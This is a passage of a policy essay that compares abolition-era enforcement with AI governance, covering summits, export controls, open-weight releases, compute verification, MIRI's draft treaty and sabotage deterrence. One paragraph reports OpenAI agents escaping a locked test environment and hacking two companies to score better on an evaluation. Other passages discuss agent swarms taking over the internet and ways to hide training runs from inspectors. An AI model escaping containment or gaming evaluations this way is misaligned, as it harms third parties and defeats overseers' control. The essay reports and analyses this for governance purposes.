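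For the same reason, many governments do not want to depend on it. Fortune reports that middle powers came to New Delhi hoping to keep the benefits of AI from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. An account with one of those companies would not satisfy them. The declaration reflects their requests for affordable computing, open-source applications and "locally relevant innovation". Open-source models are the hardest form of help for a sponsor to take back, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it. They can usually strip out its safeguards too. So the inducement that non-members value most gives the sponsor the least hold over them, and it may add to the danger that the rules are supposed to reduce.

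China mainly wants equal standing and an end to American restrictions on chips. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asserted that all countries have equal rights to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. Under Amodei's plan, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which rules out the concession Beijing would most like. There may be good reasons for that, but it leaves the United States with only persuasion to offer, as Castlereagh was before Britain offered money.

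It is hard to see what anyone could offer the United States in return for its agreement. Britain could buy Spain's signature because the Spanish treasury was empty. An administration that thinks global rules would make the country lose its lead in AI has no comparable need, and would probably have to see AI as more dangerous before it changed its policy.

### What the sponsors have given up

In 1807 Parliament banned Britain's own slave trade, the largest of any country's, without waiting for others to do the same.

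No law of that kind covers the leading American AI companies as a group. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models sold in Europe to assess severe risks and report serious incidents, and California has a narrower law on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. China has required security assessments and registration for public chatbots since 2023, though mainly to control their output. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety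 Promises*.

Much of the pressure for restraint comes from people inside the companies. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signers soon numbered 1,324 (Willison 2026) and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

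The signers wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), but their statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed it as a company in similar terms, saying it expects that "at some point in the future" the world may need to pace AI (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The statement resembles an 1814 petition for a conference on abolition more than it does the 1807 Act, although the signers had something to lose, since they were asking their government to gain the power to hold back their own employers.

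Amodei went further in September, committing Anthropic, without waiting for anyone else, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the evaluators have started. He proposes an American law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, limit how fast AI systems can improve their own successors, and let the government pace the most advanced training. Under that limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had also delayed training.

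These steps are real, but they come in the opposite order from Britain's. Britain gave up the trade first and asked for the right of search years later. Anthropic has agreed to something like a search, but most of the slowdown still depends on other companies and governments agreeing to it. Amodei's September plan limits the rate of progress in its second step, which requires industry-wide coordination and, for some measures, government help with legal obstacles.

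He thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because others would continue and he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first. Henry Dundas made much the same argument against an immediate ban on the slave trade, and later events largely supported it. Abolitionists could answer that Britain should stop doing wrong whatever other countries did. An AI company that believes its rivals would be more careless has a stronger case than Dundas had, because the outcome depends on who builds the systems as well as how many people do.

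Britain's ban did not help a captive if a Portuguese ship carried him instead, but an AI company that slows down makes its own models less dangerous even if its rivals continue. This matters most for the most advanced models, which worry people most. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on an evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does. OpenAI's pause suggests that AI companies are not always in this position, because a company that has lost control of its agents may have its own reasons to stop, at least for a while.

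In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic is still racing. Amodei argues that a leading company with good practices pushes its rivals to adopt them, because recruits and customers reward those practices. Mowshowitz answers that the leader's example also teaches rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that a company in second place can set a good example too. Amodei concedes in a footnote that it can, though less powerfully. A British abolitionist who had stayed in the slave trade to improve its standards would have faced the same objection, and few would have believed him. The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, since he thinks AI can do enormous good if companies build it carefully, and no abolitionist thought that about the slave trade.

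### A wrong to victims and a risk to everyone

Witnesses could describe the harm the slave trade was doing, and by 1815 the reluctant states argued mainly about when to end it. Much of the case for AI safety rules rests on harm that has not happened yet. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He may be right, but a foreign minister today cannot check that estimate as easily as one in 1815 could have found out how many people a slave ship carried.

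Experts do not agree either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers on how likely advanced AI was to lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and roughly half to three-fifths put it below 10 percent. Two governments with the same values can disagree about whether to delay a training run if one thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten and the other thinks it is one in ten thousand. British diplomats could accuse Spain of hypocrisy because it had called the slave trade inhumane in a treaty, but that charge would be unfair against a government that believes the risk from AI is lower.

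This makes shame a weak tool for spreading AI safety rules, but it may make self-interest a much stronger one. Spanish planters gained from the slave trade and Africans suffered from it, so Britain had to give Spain some other reason to stop. A catastrophe caused by an AI system could harm the country that built it as much as any other. A government that came to believe in the danger would have its own reason to act, and the sponsor could concentrate on evidence instead of compensation. The scientific panels are therefore more important to AI rules than anything comparable was to abolition.

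The contrast has exceptions, because some AI norms are about wrongs in the ordinary sense. People don't need to estimate any probabilities to object to a machine choosing whom to kill, and human control over military decisions is the one principle Trump and Xi are reported to have agreed on. The companies that OpenAI's agents broke into had already been harmed.

There is also a moral argument. A few companies are exposing several billion people to a danger that those people did not accept and, in most countries, cannot vote on. That would be wrong even if the risk were fairly small, just as it is wrong to drive drunk even if you arrive safely. States outside the drafting group could make this argument with more authority than the states that host the companies. But the argument does not settle how small a risk is acceptable, and the same states also want the benefits of AI.

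### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He had made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Vance made the general argument in Paris, suggesting that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom the regulation would benefit. Big companies can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than new ones. Release rules are also hardest on companies that publish open-weight models, because anyone can download and run these models and nobody can recall them afterwards. Much of the industry signed a letter in favour of open weights in the summer of 2026, but Anthropic did not. According to Willison, Anthropic replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but wanted a crackdown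 on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

The details of Amodei's proposal are a fairly good answer to Sacks. A company looking for protection would want one federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. But in the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, and he says that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. A wait before using a much stronger model would also apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic.

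That answer is more convincing in Washington than it would be in Beijing. Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was reassuring American readers, but a Chinese official could quote the sentence as proof that the rules would lock in the present order. Foreign ministers had less direct evidence when they suspected British abolitionists of serving the sugar planters. Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei here, summarises him as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That is a sensible reason for Americans to slow down, but it also implies that they would do so only as far as their lead allows.

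A rule can both protect incumbents and reduce danger, just as the West Indian planters and the petitioners of 1814 wanted the same policy for different reasons. So the motive behind a proposal does not show whether it is good, but it does affect whether other governments will accept it. Britain could eventually point to its losses from the ban, but the AI companies and the American government have so far lost little that would impress a rival.

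China's support for global rules is open to the same suspicion. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen in November he called for coordination on safety. A country that trails in advanced chips loses little by asking the leader to accept common limits. Proposing a specific limit on training that also bound Chinese companies would test China's support, but the American government has shown no wish to do so.

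States with no frontier AI companies complain that they have no say. Castlereagh insisted on opening the slave trade talks at Vienna to all eight powers, but in AI the United States and China have found it easier to talk to each other alone, and the American government has voted against the UN panel's membership. The practical argument for a small group is that only a few countries have companies able to build the most dangerous systems, so an agreement among them would cover most of the risk. But Nigeria, which signed at Bletchley and was missing from the first New Delhi list, would bear its share of a catastrophe without a vote on how to prevent it.

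## Checking and enforcing AI safety rules beyond the states that accept them

A government that accepted limits on AI development would want to know whether its rivals were keeping to them. Where a treaty allowed searches, British officers could board a ship and look for captives or shackles. An inspector in a data centre would see racks of chips, which look the same whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The texts that governments adopted at the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi don't provide for inspections, so states that want to check on each other have to observe from outside, trace purchases and spy.

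### What outsiders can see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre can get before outsiders can no longer detect it. It measures size in H100s, Nvidia chips that cost about $30,000 each in 2025. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts day and night, and its cooling plant looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips has the kind of cooling equipment found at hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

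Satellites seem to detect data centres reliably down to about 10 megawatts. The evidence for that figure is thin, since it comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller ones.

| Method | What it can show | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Cooling plant at sites above about 10 megawatts | Nobody's |
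| Overflights | The same signs in more detail | The state that controls the airspace |
| Electricity records | Large loads that stay flat day and night | The power company and, in practice, its government |
| Monitors attached to chips | What the chips are computing | The owner and its government |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Possibly a site of any size | Nobody's, but the sources run the risk |

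The other approach is to count chips. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings for only about 15 percent of the total, because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. New chips are much easier to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

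How much the hidden chips matter depends on the rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Their draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If the chips ran at half that rate, a container holding 100 of them would reach the limit in

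$$\frac{10^{24}}{100 \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about four months, and no satellite would notice. The draft therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site, which means that governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Better training methods also cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so the sites that inspectors have to find keep getting smaller.

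### What inspectors could check inside

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks on anyone who uses thousands of AI chips for months. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, and interviews with staff.

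In a technical check, a company might declare what it has run. Inspectors would then pick part of the declared work at random, rerun it on a small cluster of computers that both sides have secured, and compare the results. They would also use power readings to check whether the declared work accounts for all of the chips' time. The inspectors could learn only whether the company had complied, without seeing its models or code. This would reassure the owner much as the boarding officer's certificate did under the 1862 treaty, though with better guarantees.

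Baker and colleagues judge that cheats could get around the technical layers until engineers substantially improve them. A Chinese owner of an American chip would also have to trust that its built-in features reported only what the treaty allowed. Governments could start using the staff-based layers much sooner, but a state might evade them by keeping a secret project small and staffing it with loyal people.

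Research is harder to police than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers used fewer than eight H100s to develop around half of the technical innovations behind two leading models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He suggests instead paying informants and monitoring the researchers themselves, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. American securities regulators give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties they collect and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Britain's 1807 Act gave informers half. But AI systems, which are much easier to copy and hide than scientists, are doing a growing share of this research.

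### Who would rule on a suspected breach

The mixed commissions had a judge from each side and drew lots when the two disagreed. Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would rule on suspected breaches, and its first members would be the United States and China. A state that suspected another would ask it for an explanation, due within five days. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the suspecting state could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The Council would have to approve the visit by consensus, and the host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

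Either of the two members could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. At Freetown, the British and Brazilian judges disagreed about ten ships, and under a consensus rule all ten would have gone free. The draft partly makes up for this by giving the United States and China all the information that the treaty's technical staff collect, so that each can reach its own conclusion. For every other country, the Council would work more like a court on which that country had no judge.

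The model for the challenge inspection is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand one and gives the accused state no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, just as the Anglo-American courts of 1862 never heard a case. In both instances, this could mean that the threat works, or that governments would rather not make the accusation.

Evidence about AI would also usually be less clear than captives in a ship's hold. For doubtful cases, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, let inspectors read the code, and in an emergency demand that the owner switch off the chips. Someone would still have to decide when the doubts justified the next step.

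Only the American government currently handles suspected breaches of American export rules. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, in 2024 on suspicion that chips were reaching China illegally, which Megaspeed denies. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. President Trump described the disagreement in terms of relations with China rather than whether Megaspeed had broken the rules. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that he said one side "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants "a blowup", and that he called both views acceptable.

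### Rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Biden administration's chip rule would have limited this, but the Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it only on 16 November 2026. In the meantime, AsiaOne reports, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

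Under the replacement, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the department's export bureau as saying these countries pose an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to firms headquartered in China have 90 days to get a licence or face export restrictions themselves.

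The list covers only five countries, so a dealer can look for a sixth, and the trade may shift as it did after Spain's treaty of 1835. The rule about headquarters is better designed because it follows the customer instead of the place, like Palmerston's instruction to judge a slaver by where its owner lived. It probably has the same weakness, because a Chinese company could rent through a front company elsewhere. The rule also exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Two leading Chinese AI developers are in those businesses, since Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance owns TikTok, so a lot depends on how officials read the exemption.

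### Published models

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026. That day the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index of general ability, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. Since 4 November anyone has been able to download the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and run it independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

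Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model 81 percent and the previous model, K3, 33.3 percent. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. No treaty obliged Moonshot to make them, which suggests that a safety norm can spread to a company whose government has signed nothing specific. But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3, and someone who wanted a more capable one could download V4.1-Flash from Moonshot's Chinese rival DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 percent on the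 same test.

This gap looks like flag switching, since a developer under looser rules serves customers that developers under stricter rules turn away, but it is harder to close. A slaver who moved to the Portuguese flag had to keep sailing, so the navy could catch him on his next voyage once Parliament let it seize Portuguese ships in 1839. If China banned open releases, every existing copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would still work.

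The need for chips still limits who can run the new model. K3, the model it builds on, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 to 40 H100 chips, which together cost more than $1 million in 2025, although a compressed version might need half as many. A lone hobbyist therefore cannot easily run the full model, but a well-funded criminal group can rent enough chips. Governments could make that harder by monitoring every cluster above 16 H100s, at least until smaller models become as capable.

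### Withholding chips and trade

A few companies such as TSMC and ASML, based in a few friendly countries, can decide who gets advanced chips, whereas any decent shipyard could build a slave ship. That is the best case for export controls. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the November rule would affect China much more than blacklisting Megaspeed.

Kimi K3.1 Pro casts doubt on how well the chip controls work. In July the White House accused its developer, Moonshot, of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the controls failed to keep those chips from Moonshot. If it is false, a Chinese company can get within three points of the leading model without them. The controls may still have slowed Moonshot down, since nobody knows what it would have built with unlimited hardware.

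The controls are also poorly suited to spreading safety rules, because a Chinese company cannot gain access to chips by testing its models carefully. The export bureau describes their purpose as keeping sensitive technology from people who would threaten American national security. By contrast, Portuguese ministers knew they could end the seizures under the 1839 Act by signing a treaty, and Parliament repealed the Portuguese part of the Act once Portugal signed. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries, which would give Chinese companies a similar way out. But a threat to cut off supplies works only while the buyer is still receiving them. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though Washington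 allowed it.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in which an international body would certify countries, not companies, as meeting agreed AI standards. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries the inputs for AI. Later proposals have mostly kept the export restrictions. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three would control exports of AI chips, and only the MIRI draft would also cut off non-members' access to cloud computing.

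Trade exclusion gives a small state a strong reason to join without anyone having to inspect or threaten it. Castlereagh's sugar boycott had the same appeal but failed because the members did not want to give up the goods. An import ban on the products of AI would be harder to maintain. A customs officer could recognise a barrel of Brazilian sugar, but could not tell whether an engineer had designed a pump with an uncertified model. The ban would also put the least pressure on the United States and China, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either.

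### A treaty with force behind it

The MIRI draft deals with non-members most directly. Scher and colleagues argue that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries would hold only until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years later. The treaty therefore has to reach everyone, and members would start with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed and there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the site.

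The draft limits this power. Force must be a last resort and proportionate. The attacker must say publicly what would end the operation, and may not use it to change a government or annex territory, both of which Britain did at Lagos. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each attack afterwards.

If, as MIRI assumes, superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, the treaty could hardly exempt states that refuse to sign. A government that thinks the risk is tiny would disagree, and such a government might well be the target of an attack. The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Like Kosoko at Lagos, a non-member has promised nothing, and the promise not to retaliate does not bind it or its allies. Scher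 and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this, and propose starting with transparency measures.

### Threats of sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states would break a treaty with no force behind it. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Schmidt used to run Google.) They propose relying on a threat they say already exists, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to disable the project, since they would be threatened if it succeeded or if the state lost control of it. Rivals would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and as a last resort use missiles.

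States can threaten to sabotage a rival's large data centres without a treaty or mutual trust. These sites are easy to see and to damage, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground. They also want rivals to agree on what each step of escalation means, put data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary online service by mistake.

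Several replies concern whether the threat would keep working. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects, but the important sites may become too small to detect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI may also improve defences against hacking. If covert sabotage stopped working, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

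The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the nuclear case in a simple model. A first strike succeeds with probability *π* and wins a prize *V*. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage *D*, and either way the strike costs *I*. Striking pays only if

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

If the victim can almost certainly hit back, *π* is close to zero and no realistic prize is large enough to justify a strike. More destructive weapons raise *D* and make a strike even less attractive. In a race to build AI as capable as people, the model includes no similar deterrent. A state that waits does not make a catastrophe less likely, because its rival carries on, and it is left with almost nothing if the rival succeeds. Threats of sabotage are meant to supply the missing retaliation, so the model is an objection to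 them only if sabotage would fail.

The danger of war is harder to answer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless, but allows that either might take the risk, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Rivals would therefore tend to ignore a threat of attack early, when a cyberattack might be enough, and believe it only in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back even though China had no bomb to retaliate with until 1964. Britain used its warships against Portugal, Brazil and Lagos but never tried the same on France or the United States, though neither could have retaliated with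 anything like a nuclear strike.

### How many breaches could go unnoticed

About four in five slave ships escaped condemnation. Britain could tolerate this because each voyage was a separate harm and the traders wanted profit, so every capture did some good and Britain could continue until Brazil and Cuba closed their ports.

Some AI harms are similar. Each case of fraud, faked sexual images or everyday hacking does limited damage, and the people responsible care about costs, so catching one in five would help. Chip controls can also work despite leaks, as long as the aim is to slow a rival down. If customs officers seized a fifth of all smuggled chips, the effect would be like a tax of about 25 percent, similar to that of the navy's patrols, and a well-funded AI company would probably pay it.

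Other harms need only one success. Once a developer publishes a model that can help an amateur make a pandemic virus, catching the next four developers does not undo it. The same is true of a secret project that builds a system nobody can control. Suppose that *n* such projects start, that governments catch each in time with probability *q*, and that an uncaught project ends in catastrophe with probability *c*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

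$$1 - \bigl(1 - (1-q)c\bigr)^{n}.$$

If there were ten projects, and each uncaught one had a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe (both numbers are only illustrations), catching one in five, the Royal Navy's rate, would leave a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. Catching nine in ten would lower it to just under 10 percent, and catching 99 in 100 to about 1 percent.

Deterrence can reduce the risk as much as detection can. If the threat of punishment cut the number of projects from ten to one, the risk would fall to 8 percent even at the navy's rate. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Slave traders had much less to fear, since a captured crew usually went free and the owner lost only a ship.

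Inspectors also have longer to find a data centre, which stays in one place, than patrols had to catch a slave ship, which was at sea for a matter of months. If inspectors had a one-in-five chance of finding a hidden site each month, they would have a 93 percent chance of finding it within a year. That estimate is too hopeful because it assumes each month's chance is independent. If the satellites and the power company miss a site in January, they will probably miss it in February as well. A new chance does arise when an insider decides to report the site, or when a new recruit has doubts about the project.
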